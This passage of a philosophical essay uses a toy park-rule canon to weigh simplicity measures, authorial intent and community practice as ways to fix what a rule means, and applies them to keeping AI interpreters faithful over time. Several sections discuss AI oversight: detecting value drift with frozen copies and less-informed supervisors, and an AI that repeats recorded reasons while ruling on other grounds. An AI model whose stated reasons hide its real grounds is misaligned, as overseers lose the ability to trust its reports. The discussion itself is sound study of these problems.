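Nobody can work out the ranking for wheelchairs, because a definition of "motor" or "mobility aid" in terms of charge and mass would be unimaginably long. The theory implies that one of two park rules is more natural than the other, but a keeper could never check which. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Legal categories seem equally hard to fit, since a licensed vehicle and an unlicensed one may be physically identical. Some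 philosophers sympathetic to much of Lewis's programme want to do without perfectly natural properties, and *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes revised versions of his accounts that don't need them.

### Counting symbols

The third standard gives each hypothesis a numerical weight. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed basing this weight on the length of the computer programs that express the hypothesis. A program L bits long gets the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one. This supplies the weighting that Arvan's argument lacks.

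A related method, minimum description length, goes back to Jorma Rissanen in the 1970s. It selects the hypothesis H for which

length of H + length of the data, once H is known

is smallest. An elaborate hypothesis has to earn its extra length by shortening the description of the data.

Take a tiny language with eight symbols for the park: the five recorded features, "and", "or" and "not". Eight symbols need three bits each. If "and" and "or" come before the two things they join, the language needs no brackets. "Bar whatever is motorised and not on an emergency call" becomes

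and – motorised – not – on call

which is four symbols, or 12 bits.

No rule shorter than "motorised and not on call" fits the canon. A rule must mention the motor to distinguish the bicycle from the bus, and the emergency call to distinguish the ambulance from the bus. Joining the two features takes a third symbol, but "motorised and on call" admits the bus and "motorised or on call" bars the ambulance, so a fourth symbol, "not", is necessary.

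To admit the wheelchair, a rule must also mention ownership, the only thing that separates the wheelchair from the bus. It must mention wheels or passengers as well, to distinguish the wheelchair from the empty tracked machine. The shortest such rule takes nine symbols, or 27 bits. One rule of that length is "motorised, and not on call, and either city-owned or carrying nobody", which restates the rule with the exception for private, occupied machines. It is 15 bits longer than the shortest statement of the plain rule. Between these two statements alone, Solomonoff's weights favour barring the wheelchair by 2^15 to 1, or 32,768 to 1.

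The wheelchair case was an exact tie when each surviving rule had one vote. Both rules still fit all four rulings, which have not changed, so the factor of 32,768 comes entirely from the rules' lengths.

Minimum description length supports a more cautious conclusion about the same canon. The outcomes are four yes/no answers, which take 4 bits to write down. The shortest rule that reproduces them takes 12, so it would be shorter for the keepers to list the outcomes, and the data give no evidence of a rule. If further rulings all agreed with the plain rule, it would become shorter than the list at the thirteenth ruling. The method also allows a rule that gets a ruling wrong if it saves enough length, whereas a rule for a canon must reproduce every ruling.

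### The same rules in other words

Other symbols could have been chosen, and small changes to the eight used here change which rule is shortest. The table gives the shortest rule that fits all four rulings in each of five vocabularies, along with its results for the wheelchair and for a second undecided case, a paramedic riding to a patient on a pedal bicycle.

| Vocabulary | Shortest rule that fits: bar whatever is … | Symbols | Wheelchair | Paramedic on bicycle |
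|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features, "and", "or", "not" | motorised and not on call | 4 | barred | admitted |
| "Exactly one of" replaces "or" | exactly one of motorised and on call | 3 | barred | barred |
| "Mobility aid" added to the first vocabulary | motorised and not on call | 4 | barred | admitted |
| "Mobility aid" added, and "motor vehicle" replaces "motorised" | a motor vehicle and not on call | 4 | admitted | admitted |
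| "Motal" replaces "motorised" | motal and not on call | 4 | barred until 2050, then admitted | admitted |

The second vocabulary is ordinary. Most programming languages have an operator for "exactly one of", and the other two words can express "or". The resulting rule bars entry when there is a motor or an emergency but not both. It fits every case in the canon, but it would bar the paramedic.

The third vocabulary has a word for mobility aids, so it can express a rule that keeps the private car out and lets the wheelchair in. That rule, "Motorised, and not on call, and not a mobility aid", takes seven symbols. But the canon contains no mobility aid, so the four-symbol rule still fits it. The four-symbol rule is still the shortest one that fits, so the wheelchair stays out even with the better vocabulary.

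The result changes in the fourth vocabulary, where the basic word is "motor vehicle" and does not cover powered wheelchairs. Some road traffic codes define the term in much this way. The four-symbol rule now admits the wheelchair, and a rule that bars it needs six symbols, as in "a motor vehicle or a mobility aid, and not on call". People who talk about engines and people who talk about traffic would each follow the simplest rule that fits, but they would give opposite answers about the wheelchair.

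A well-known theorem limits the damage. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x in the programming language U, where U can express any computation. For any two such languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses a program, written in U, that runs programs written in V. Putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. The constant c is the length of the added program, which is the same for every x. Mathematicians call this result the invariance theorem, and it also holds with U and V swapped, with its own constant.

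The constant c hardly matters for data that run to billions of bits, but it is huge compared with a small canon. Even a complete list of rulings on all 32 types takes only 32 bits, while a program that translates one practical programming language into another may need thousands. The theorem therefore allows two languages to rank the park rules in completely different orders. One can also easily build a language that favours any chosen rule. In the new language, the single digit 0 stands for that rule, and every program of the old language still works with a 1 in front of it. The new language can express everything the old one could with one extra bit, and the favoured rule is now one bit long.

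In practice, people would reject such a language and insist on ordinary words, or on words that pick out real similarities. They would then be relying on entrenchment or naturalness to choose the vocabulary, and counting symbols only compares rules after that choice. If rulings kept arriving, the choice would gradually matter less, because an interpreter with awkward words would have to give up its mistaken rules one after another. But the keepers closed their list at four. Some keepers might prefer to limit in advance which rules an interpreter may consider, and a finite list can then sometimes be enough.

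### What simplicity can make true

Kripke considered the reply that the man must have meant addition because that is the simplest hypothesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among ten candidate facts that the sceptic rejects. Kripke answered that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only when there is already a fact for them to be about. Physicists may prefer the simpler of two theories of the electron, but a being who could see electrons directly would not need to. If the sceptic is right that there is no fact about what the man meant, neither hypothesis states one, and the simplicity of one of them cannot supply it. Kripke also thought there might be merit in the point that a Martian could find quus simpler, but he did not rest his answer on it.

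This is a good objection to description length and entrenchment, at least if we treat them as evidence. Someone who tells the keepers that the short rule is probably the intended one assumes that there was an intended rule.

In Lewis's theory, simplicity, understood as naturalness, helps make it true that the man meant addition, along with his use of the word. An omniscient being would see that the man's sums fit both functions and that addition is the more natural one, and those two facts together would settle what he meant. Kripke's distinction between choosing a hypothesis and making it true therefore does not refute the theory. One can still doubt that meaning works this way, but Lewis does offer the kind of fact that the sceptic says is missing.

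Kripke and Crispin Wright raise another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expects opponents to press against Lewis as well. People know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from their past sums, and it is hard to see how they could if meaning depended on which hypothesis about those sums is simplest. This seems right about a speaker's own words. The objection has much less force against a later interpreter, who has to work out what somebody else meant by the founding text. Inferring the most natural reading would be an ordinary way to do that.

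A third objection is more troubling for a founding text. If the structure of the world determines the meaning, the speaker seems to contribute little. Lewis can answer that use comes first, so authors who want an unnatural rule need only say so clearly. But whoever wrote "No vehicles in the park" said very little, and naturalness would decide most of the 32 types for them.

### Why a founding text might not be simple

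Even a perfect measure of simplicity would not explain why the simplest rule should be the true one. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, asks how a fixed bias towards simplicity can help anyone find a truth that may be complex, and finds the textbook answers "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". A simple rule can fit many cases and still be false. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, and "it always gives a prime" is far shorter than any rule with exceptions, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

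Kelly justifies starting with the simplest theory without assuming that the world is simple. An inquirer who wants to reach the truth with as few changes of mind as possible does best to start with the simplest theory and abandon it only when the evidence requires. In the park, an interpreter would start with "motorised and not on call" and add an exception if a ruling forced one. This is sensible advice while the authors can still correct mistakes. But a closed canon will produce no new rulings, so an interpreter who starts with the short rule will keep it even if it is wrong.

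Reasons for preferring simple theories of nature may not apply to rules people make. Elliott Sober and Michael Huemer have independently argued that scientists' best reasons for valuing simplicity do not carry over to philosophical theories. These reasons may still hold for someone reconstructing the rules of a social practice, which is close to what an interpreter does. But a founding text is often the product of bargaining and may contain clauses that no single author would have chosen.

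The slave trade clause of the United States Constitution of 1787 is an example. Some southern states would not join a union that could immediately stop the import of enslaved people, while other delegates wanted Congress to have that power. They compromised by forbidding Congress to prohibit the trade before 1808. If a canon closed in 1800 had recorded only facts and outcomes, with every attempted ban struck down, the shortest rule to fit it would have been "Congress may not prohibit the trade." That rule would have been wrong from 1808 on, because the correct rule, like grue, included a date.

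The example also suggests a better argument for simplicity. The drafters wrote the date down because no reader could have guessed it. People who want others to obey a text have reason to state any exception that would surprise readers, so the park rule's failure to mention 2050 is evidence against the motal rule. This argument is about how people communicate, and it would work equally well if "motal" were the shorter word.

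Simplicity does less to settle the case of the wheelchair. "No vehicles in the park" mentions neither wheelchairs nor emergencies, yet the first interpreter admitted the ambulance. A rule that barred every motor would have been shorter and closer to the text than one with an exception for ambulances. If the drafters left that exception unwritten because they thought it obvious, they may have thought the same about wheelchairs.

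## The view that the authors' intent selects the rule

A drafter who doesn't write down an exception because she thinks it obvious still intends it. In a note beside section 70 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the man must have thought of dice when he made the request, and hardly anyone would say he must. We accept that he meant to exclude gambling, although he never considered it and the shorter rule "any game at all" also fits his words.

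On the view that the authors' intent selects the rule, the canon is evidence of what the authors meant. People wrote the founding text, "No vehicles in the park", because they wanted something, and the first interpreter had a reason for each of the four rulings. A later interpreter should therefore ask which intentions would have led to these rulings. This question excludes nearly all of the 268,435,456 rules that fit the canon, because nobody would have had a reason to want them. One such rule admits 13 of the 28 open types and bars the other 15 in no pattern.

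Evidence about the authors can also support a complicated rule as easily as a simple one, which is an advantage over counting symbols. Anyone who knew of the bargain behind the slave trade clause would have expected its date. Courts have long read texts in this way. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, the New York judges who refused a murderer his inheritance cited a law of Bologna that severely punished whoever drew blood in the streets. They noted that it did not apply to a barber who opened a vein in the street, as barbers then did to treat the sick, presumably because the lawmakers had been thinking of fights.

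### Three things called intent

"The authors' intent" may mean the outcomes the authors pictured, the general principle they had in mind, or the purpose they wanted that principle to serve. Suppose the drafters of the park rule discussed cars, delivery vans and motorcycles. They would have summed up their principle as "nothing that moves people or goods under its own power", and their purpose was to let people on foot use the park without fear of being run over. The table applies each kind of intent to four cases.

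| Case | Outcomes they pictured | Principle: no powered transport | Purpose: people on foot are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car with its driver | barred | barred | barred |
| Private powered wheelchair with its user | not pictured | barred | admitted |
| Working army lorry fixed to a plinth as a war memorial | not pictured | barred | admitted |
| Bicycle race | not pictured | admitted | barred |

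The lorry example comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's 1958 reply to Hart's essay. A lorry in perfect working order is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller thought nobody could say whether the ban covered this one without asking what the ban was for.

The four rulings don't show which kind of intent the first interpreter followed. The bus and the tracked machine are both powered and dangerous, the hire bicycle is neither to any great degree, and anyone might let in an ambulance on call. Someone who reads the canon as evidence of intent therefore still has to choose between the principle and the purpose, and whether the wheelchair is admitted depends on that choice.

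American lawyers have argued about a similar choice for decades. The first Congress proposed a ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in 1789, and the next year it made theft punishable by up to 39 lashes. If the outcomes its members pictured are decisive, the ban can never forbid whipping, but if the principle is decisive, it forbids whipping if whipping is cruel, even if the members thought otherwise. Dworkin, who argued for the principle, compared the drafters to a father who tells his children to treat nobody unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to cases he never thought of, and they could convince him that one of his own examples was mistaken. Dworkin's opponents answer that such a broad principle lets later judges replace the authors' opinions with their own, which a founding text is supposed to prevent.

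Following a rule's purpose alone goes further than the authors did. People on foot would be safer still if the park let in no bicycles or ambulances, but the first interpreter admitted both. The United States Supreme Court remarked in 1987 that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". Drafters also decide how far to pursue a purpose, and an interpreter who looks only at the purpose ignores that decision.

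Most drafters never consider which kind of intent they want later readers to follow, and if they did leave an instruction about it, a later interpreter would have to decide what that instruction meant.

### Reasons beside the rulings

The easiest way to preserve intent is to write the reason next to each ruling. Suppose the first interpreter had added a note: "I barred A and B because they were motorised and not on an emergency call. I admitted C because it had no motor and D because it was on call. Nothing else about any case will ever matter." Only two features now count, which gives four combinations, and the canon settles three of them. Two rules remain, differing only over unmotorised things on an emergency call, such as the paramedic on her bicycle. Without the note, it would take 27 further rulings to narrow the canon to two rules.

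Lawyers call the reason behind a precedent its ratio, though they disagree about how to find it. Reasons may help language models too, since in one experiment, stating them changed what a model learned from the same examples.

Under this note the wheelchair stays out. If the interpreter had instead written that it barred the bus because the bus could injure pedestrians and no emergency justified the risk, the wheelchair would probably be allowed in. The keepers would also have learned that they should record how dangerous each thing is, which is not one of their five features.

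But reasons are words, so the sceptic can ask whether "nothing else" covered ownership, just as he questioned "count" and "endanger", and a written reason can't refute him. The keepers, however, only aim to notice when a later version reads the text differently from the first. A version that makes an exception for private, occupied machines would pass a test on the rulings alone. But it can't also accept that only the motor and the call matter, unless it misunderstands "nothing else" in a way that happens to protect its other mistake. That combination is possible, but it seems much less likely than a slightly wrong rule about vehicles.

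However, comparing two paragraphs of reasoning takes judgement, so the keepers now need a reader they trust. A system could also repeat the recorded reasons but decide new cases on other grounds. The recorded reasons may not be the real ones. Human judges sometimes reach a result first and look for a justification afterwards, and an AI system's written explanation need not describe what produced its ruling.

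### An interpreter that can be asked

However many reasons the authors write down, some future case will fall outside them. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the Bible. Its authors have influenced the world for millennia, but they wrote too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. An institution with advanced AI could store a mind instead of a text. It could use either a detailed simulation of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing borderline cases with its founders and kept a large record of what they said and did.

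The other AI systems in the institution would not then need their own reading of its goals. They would only need to predict what the stored interpreter would say, want to act on it, and ask when they were unsure. Supervisors can check these predictions against a definite answer by asking the interpreter. If everyone relies on one interpreter, its mistakes spread everywhere, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests keeping several and settling their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

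In the park example, the keepers would save a copy of the first interpreter on the day they closed the canon. When the wheelchair arrived, they would run the saved copy, describe the case and record the ruling. The copy could drift only because of what it had to learn for this one case, but that might be a lot. If the copy dated from before powered wheelchairs, somebody would have to explain what they are and who uses them. One briefing might begin with the motor and the wheelchair's weight, and another with a person who cannot walk, and the ruling might depend on which briefing the copy received.

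It is therefore hard to say when a changed judgement is drift and when it is a proper response to new facts. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the answer depends on the goal, but three signs give reason for suspicion:

- **Open contradiction.** The original values are so clearly stated that any sensible listener would see that the better-informed version now wants something incompatible with them. An interpreter of the park rule that wanted to build a road across the lawn would be an example. The checks for less obvious drift should also catch this kind.
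- **Rejection by a less-informed copy.** A short but faithful summary of what the informed version wants would convince a less-informed copy that the informed one had broken a rule it never wanted broken. The remedy is to have less-informed copies supervise and question the informed ones. Other, more limited AI systems could search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed copy object.
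- **Dependence on things that should not matter.** The ruling changes with the order in which the system heard the arguments, or with something else about the process that the system itself considers irrelevant. For important decisions, the institution would start many copies, brief each one differently and let them compare their conclusions. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies.

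If the copies still disagree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is certainly not disastrous, even if it is not the best. It could also build simple systems to recognise the argument that caused the trouble and keep it away from the interpreters. It could even halt philosophy or technological change so that unforeseen cases stop arising. An incoherent set of values could then last indefinitely because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence, and few authors would regard that as carrying out their intent.

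The check for dependence on order seems the most useful, because a ruling that changes with the order of a briefing can't rest on the text alone. An objection from a less-informed copy is harder to interpret. Suppose a copy has never heard of powered wheelchairs, and the keepers tell it that its better-informed twin now admits private, motorised machines with people aboard. The summary is accurate, and the copy may well object. It might withdraw the objection after learning what the machines are for. But it would then have the same information as its twin, and if that information causes drift, the copy would have drifted too.

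These checks also compare versions of one system only with each other. If a training error had led the first interpreter to admit every private car with a driver, every restarted copy would admit them too. The copies would agree regardless of the order of their briefings, and copies with less information would not object.

### What a machine is supposed to do

If the stored interpreter has its own standard for correct rulings, its program is the obvious place to look for it. Kripke examined this idea in a long footnote to his book and in a 1984 lecture in Austria. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript of the lecture. Kripke's target was functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, just as "carry one" is the same step in a program whether a gear or an electric pulse performs it. On that theory, meaning addition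 by "plus" might consist in running an adding program.

Kripke first points out that real machines are finite. A machine with a fixed memory can add numbers of any length if it reads them digit by digit from the right, since it only has to remember what to carry. It can't do the same for multiplication, because the amount it has to remember grows with the numbers. An ideal machine with unlimited memory could, but every physical version of it will sometimes err and eventually break down. Burgess therefore defines "nultiplication", which gives the product when both numbers are below some N and zero otherwise, where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Whatever a real machine does, its outputs will fit nultiplication as well as they fit multiplication.

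Kripke rejects the reply that a machine multiplies because it would give the product if it did not malfunction. His argument, which Burgess calls the most crucial point in the discussion, is that a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no notion of what a thing is supposed to do. The same device may be malfunctioning as a multiplier and working perfectly as a nultiplier. In Berger's (2012) volume on Kripke, Jeff Buechner makes the related point that we know a machine has broken down only if we assume which function it computes.

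With ordinary gadgets, we assume without noticing that the makers' intent selects the rule, because we know what the makers wanted. An eight-digit pocket calculator shows an error message for 99,999,999 + 1. We say that it adds and has run out of digits, rather than that it has correctly computed a function whose value at that point is "error". If the calculator, in Kripke's phrase, "just fell from the sky", we would have no designer's intention to cite. Kripke thinks the human brain is in that position, unless a god designed it and told us what it was for.

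An AI interpreter that learned from data falls in between. Engineers designed its training, but nobody designed the resulting program the way somebody designs a calculator's circuits. The engineers intended the system to rule as the text's authors meant. If we ask the engineers what the interpreter is supposed to do, they refer us to the authors' intent, which the interpreter was supposed to reveal.

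The engineers can still identify one kind of fault without any view about wheelchairs. They can count any departure from what the system's saved weights yield as an error. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that what people call miscomputation is always either a hardware problem or a programming error. If a damaged memory chip makes the interpreter admit a car, the engineers can find that hardware problem by comparing the weights in memory with the saved copy. If the undamaged interpreter admits the car, they can call that an error only by reference to what they wanted it to do.

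Functionalists have not conceded Kripke's argument. Stabler (1987) argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that a minor and natural elaboration of the usual account of computing a function avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity. Chalmers (1996) responds in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* to a different attack, Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, by developing an account of what it takes to implement one.

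The functionalists have a point, because a machine has working parts as well as outputs. An ordinary quadding machine would need a mechanism that responds when a number reaches 57, and an engineer who opened a simple adder would find none. But the engineer can't settle everything by looking inside, since a calculator's eight-digit limit is as physical as its carrying circuit. Somebody has to say that the circuit belongs to the program and the limit does not. Lewis's followers could reply that addition is the more natural function and that the world itself determines what belongs to the program. Burgess finds this idea incredible but leaves open how Kripke would answer them.

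The keepers do not need to resolve the dispute. Even if the functionalists are right that the stored interpreter computes exactly one rule, the authors may have meant a different one, and a machine can compute the wrong rule without malfunctioning.

### What a frozen copy secures

A frozen copy gives one outcome for every case that anyone can describe to it, including the 28 open types. It therefore fixes the extension of "vehicle in the park", the set of things to which the phrase applies, for as long as the file survives. The keepers can compare the frozen copy with its latest successor on all 32 types. This is certain to reveal a change on even a single type, which checking only the four rulings would probably have missed. They can also make up cases that differ in ways the five features do not record, which no closed list allows.

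To get the same answer every time, the engineers must switch off any randomness in the system's output and keep the arithmetic identical on new hardware. The copy links descriptions to outcomes, so two honest clerks who describe the same wheelchair in different words may still receive different rulings. The wording will also vary over time, because English will have changed by 2300. *AGI and Lock-in* raises a related worry about systems that keep learning, which is that people state their goals in terms of other concepts, and if those concepts shift, it is unclear what happens to the goals. Freezing the interpreter stops its concepts from shifting, but the clerks' concepts will go on changing.

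The frozen copy's answers show how it is disposed to rule, which may not be how it ought to rule. The authors could try to close this gap by declaring that "vehicle" means whatever the frozen copy says it means. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that in an ordinary game the scorer's ruling is final, but he is trying to apply a scoring rule and can get it wrong. In a game that Hart called "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says, so he can't make a mistake. Authors who declare the frozen copy right by definition choose scorer's discretion, and nobody could then complain that it had misread the text. If they make its rulings final but allow that it may err, their own intent remains the standard, and the frozen copy is only evidence of it.

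### Intentions as basic facts

Non-reductionist philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind, a view Kripke rejected. They can say that the authors meant one particular rule and that this fact needs no further support.

Kripke called this reply desperate because it leaves the state completely mysterious, including how a person can be confident of being in it. He also could not see how a finite mind could be in a state that nobody could interpret in a quus-like way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several answers. Colin McGinn objects that the sceptic has assumed, without argument, that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind, and that Kripke did without such a reduction in his earlier work. Boghossian says that Kripke would have to show that these states are inherently strange, and has not done so. John McDowell answers the second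 complaint much as Langille and Marmor answered the sceptical lawyers, by denying that everything in a person's mind needs interpreting. Someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday does not have to interpret the intention to know that staying at home would not fulfil it.

These answers seem good enough to keep the intent view defensible. Kripke shows that a basic fact about intention would be unlike the facts he was looking for, but not that there is no such fact. Boghossian's version suits the intent view particularly well, because he takes facts about the contents of thoughts to be basic and thinks it implausible that facts about the meanings of words are. The authors' thoughts would then be determinate in their own right, and the authors' words would get their meaning from those thoughts.

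Like Pannier's reply to the sceptic, the view gives the keepers no new way to find out what the authors had in mind. If Boghossian's strongest claim is right, what the authors meant might even be harder to preserve. He has argued that if facts about meaning are determinate, facts of other kinds can't fix them. Two people could then in principle be physically identical but differ in what they meant, so a perfect simulation of an author's brain would not guarantee a copy of what she meant. Other non-reductionists don't think they need to go this far.

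Wright holds that speakers have authority over what they mean because a person's own best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. This would explain why we believe the man who says he never meant gambling. It also gives the keepers a reason to ask the authors about wheelchairs while they can still answer. After the authors die, a stored interpreter can only predict the judgement they would have made, and on Wright's account the prediction does not have the same authority.

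### Drafters who agreed only on the words

Most founding texts have several authors, who often accept the same sentence for different reasons. Radin, the realist who listed four rules for *MacPherson*, argued in 1930 that there is almost no chance that several hundred legislators all have the same situations in mind. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story from the late 1940s about people of violently opposed ideologies who said they agreed on a list of human rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

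Suppose three people drafted the park rule. One wanted people on foot to be safe, another wanted quiet, and the third wanted to protect the grass. All three accepted an exception for emergencies. The city bus and the tracked machine conflict with all three aims, the hire bicycle conflicts with none, and the ambulance falls under the exception. The drafters would all have accepted every decision in the canon, so nobody could tell from it that they disagreed. Leaving emergencies aside, a thing may or may not be dangerous, noisy or bad for the grass, which makes eight combinations. The drafters agree only when a thing has all three faults or none, and they split over the other six combinations. The wheelchair is slow and quiet but leaves ruts in wet turf, so two of them would admit it and one would bar it.

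A defender of the intent view could let a majority of the drafters decide each case. The park would then bar anything with at least two of the three faults, a rule that none of the drafters held. If they voted instead on which single aim the text serves, each aim would get one vote and none would win. Their joint intent therefore depends on the voting procedure, and they never chose one.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. That might work if the groups negotiated over many disputed cases while they built the system. An interpreter that had learned only from the words and rulings everyone accepted would have no information about how the groups would have settled their differences. If the keepers instead stored simulations of the three drafters and ran them to decide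 the wheelchair case, the three would disagree.

Joseph Raz proposed a more limited kind of intent, which drafters can share even if their aims conflict. Each intends to enact what the text would ordinarily convey to people who read it by the conventions of their legal culture. All three drafters of the park rule could have had this intention, and Raz's is probably the most defensible form of the view for a text with many authors. On his account, however, whether the text bans the wheelchair depends on how people around the drafters used the word "vehicle" and read bans of this kind, not on the drafters' own hopes for safety, quiet or good grass.

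## The view that a community's practice selects the rule

On Raz's account, drafters share little except the intention that their text be read as people around them would read it. The surrounding practice matters because the drafters relied on it. Many readers of Wittgenstein give practice a larger role. They hold that an application of the park rule is right or wrong because of how a community uses the word "vehicle", teaches it and corrects its misuse, whatever any drafter had in mind. This view would suit the keepers of a canon, because people correct each other publicly. Kripke reached a view of this kind by conceding the sceptic's argument, and most of his critics reached theirs by rejecting it.

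### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke grants that no fact about a man who says "plus", considered by himself, makes it true that he meant addition and not quus. He compares this with Hume's account of causes. Hume found nothing in a single collision of billiard balls that compels the second ball to move. On his account, we say the first ball caused the movement because such collisions regularly have that result. Kripke thinks we should likewise stop looking at the speaker alone for what makes it true that he meant addition.

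Philosophers usually explain a sentence by stating what would make it true. Kripke instead asks when people are entitled to assert a sentence such as "Jones means addition by 'plus'", and what they gain by asserting it. If Jones lives alone, he may say that he means addition whenever he feels sure of it, and there is no difference between his being right and his thinking that he is right.

Other people can make that distinction. A teacher says that a child has learned to add once the child's answers match the teacher's own on enough sums, especially easy ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this test, the child may still make mistakes, as long as they are seldom bizarre and the child seems to be using the teacher's procedure. A child who answers 115 to 68 + 57 has probably forgotten to carry, so the teacher corrects the mistake. If a child answers 5 and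 keeps giving answers like that, the teacher stops saying that the child means addition.

Such statements are useful. A customer who asks a grocer for five apples expects him to count as she does, and calling someone an adder tells others that they can rely on him in such dealings.

This works only because people mostly agree. If children who had the same lessons gave different answers, teachers would have no common answers to test them against. Kripke holds that we say people have all grasped addition because they agree about sums. He does not explain their agreement by their grasp of addition, or by anything deeper.

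Arulanantham points out that Kripke lets consensus determine what people have warrant to assert and stays agnostic about what is true. Kripke therefore does not claim that 125 is the right answer because most people give it. This caution is sensible, because a theory that equated the right answer with the community's answer would face the same objections as a dispositional theory. A population, like an individual, has finite powers, and all its members might forget to carry.

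The canon resembles the teacher's test. The keepers give a new version of the system four cases, and if the answers match, they say that it means the same thing by "vehicle" as the first interpreter did. But a teacher can also recognise a wrong answer to a sum that neither she nor the child has seen before, whereas the list does not let the keepers recognise a wrong answer to a new case.

Critics doubt that Kripke can rely even on the teacher's test. The test is a rule about when a teacher may properly call a pupil an adder, and the sceptic has questioned every rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the condition might change at some date, as it does for "grue". For example, the rule might be to call pupils adders if they agree with the teacher before 2050 and if they disagree with her afterwards. Kripke can answer that teachers in fact go on in the ordinary way, but that doesn't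 show that the other way would be a mistake.

Fultner (1989), in *Rules in Context*, raises a different objection. Kripke admits that the community as a whole answers to no standard. If everybody began to say that 68 + 57 is 5, nobody would be in a position to correct them. Fultner concludes that Kripke has no right to call a lone dissenter wrong either, since the dissenter has only failed to conform. This seems too quick in the case of grocers, who need little more than conformity. The objection is more serious for a founding text, because people often appeal to such texts to say that a whole society has gone wrong.

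### Following a rule without interpreting it

John McDowell and the Oxford philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think Kripke went wrong before he appealed to the community. In works published in 1984, they denied that a person who understands "plus" has a sign in his mind that still needs interpreting. For Baker and Hacker, someone who doesn't know that 1,002 comes after 1,000 in the series "add 2" doesn't yet know which rule "add 2" is, rather than having grasped the rule and failed to connect it with a case. They see no gap between a rule and its applications that a fact would have to bridge.

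In section 198 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that a person goes by a signpost only if there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In a country without that custom, a pointed board on a pole would not direct anyone, and a notice explaining it would need a custom of its own. On this reading, practice is more than a clue to what the board means, since without it the board would not be a signpost. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) similarly summarises these passages as saying that to follow a rule is to take part in a practice in which some applications count as correct and others as incorrect.

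Fultner illustrates how much people leave to such a practice with Claire, who tells Roger to do the dishes, and Roger, who goes down to his pottery studio and starts making plates and bowls. Claire could word her order more carefully, but Roger could misread the new wording too. Most people need no better wording because they share what Fultner calls a background understanding, which nobody can write out in full. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (2022), cite a real case from the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, she told her three young sons to keep out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and not park their bicycles on the front steps. They ate the daisies on the dining table, which none of her rules forbade.

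McDowell disagrees with Baker and Hacker about whether the practice must be shared. He holds that members of a language community can hear what others mean without inferring it. Baker and Hacker require only that a practice be regular, so a lifelong castaway could follow rules by himself. Kripke would say that a castaway follows rules if he passes the tests we apply to one another. The difference could matter for an interpreter that outlived everyone who shared its practice. On Baker and Hacker's account, it could still follow the park rule if it had mastered the technique, whereas on Kripke's, nobody would be left to judge whether it did.

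Either way, the reading helps the keepers only if the AI system has already acquired the technique, and they were using the canon to find out whether it had.

### Judges as an interpretive community

In law, one candidate for the relevant community is the interpretive community. Blatt (2001) argues in *Interpretive Communities* that a text acquires meaning only by reference to its readers, whose shared understanding makes up its interpretive community. Owen Fiss had given the idea its best-known legal form in a 1982 article, which opposed scholars such as Tushnet who thought that judges could reach any result they liked. Fiss accepted that judging involves personal choice, but held that "disciplining rules" constrain it. These rules specify which materials a judge should consider, such as the wording, the history and the likely consequences, and how much weight each deserves. They bind her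 because her office makes her a member of a community that recognises them.

Stanley Fish, who had made the phrase "interpretive community" famous in literary studies, replied in 1984 with a story about basketball. A coach tells a player who has never been in a real game to take only good shots, and explains that a good shot is one taken close to the basket with a clear view. In the last seconds, with the team one point behind, the player has the ball but opponents surround him. He holds it until time runs out because he doesn't have a good shot. Fish argued that disciplining rules are also texts, and need interpreting as much as the statutes they are supposed to control. They can't make up for not knowing the game, and players who do know it don't need them. Fish still thought judges were constrained, because long training shapes what they see as a plausible reading before they consult any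 rule.

Fish seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, and it also applies to an AI interpreter. Telling the interpreter to "give words their ordinary meaning" will do little if it hasn't been trained to recognise ordinary meaning, and is probably unnecessary if it has.

Fiss also relied on the authority of courts. The constitutional lawyer Sanford Levinson, in a 1984 essay, quotes his remark that a judge "speaks with the authority of the Pope". When judges disagree, a higher court decides, and Fiss thought this hierarchy prevents disputes from destroying the community. But a court can end a dispute without persuading anyone. Levinson describes Fiss as a partisan of the Supreme Court as it had been since 1954, when it ruled against segregated schools. Americans who hated that ruling were still bound by it.

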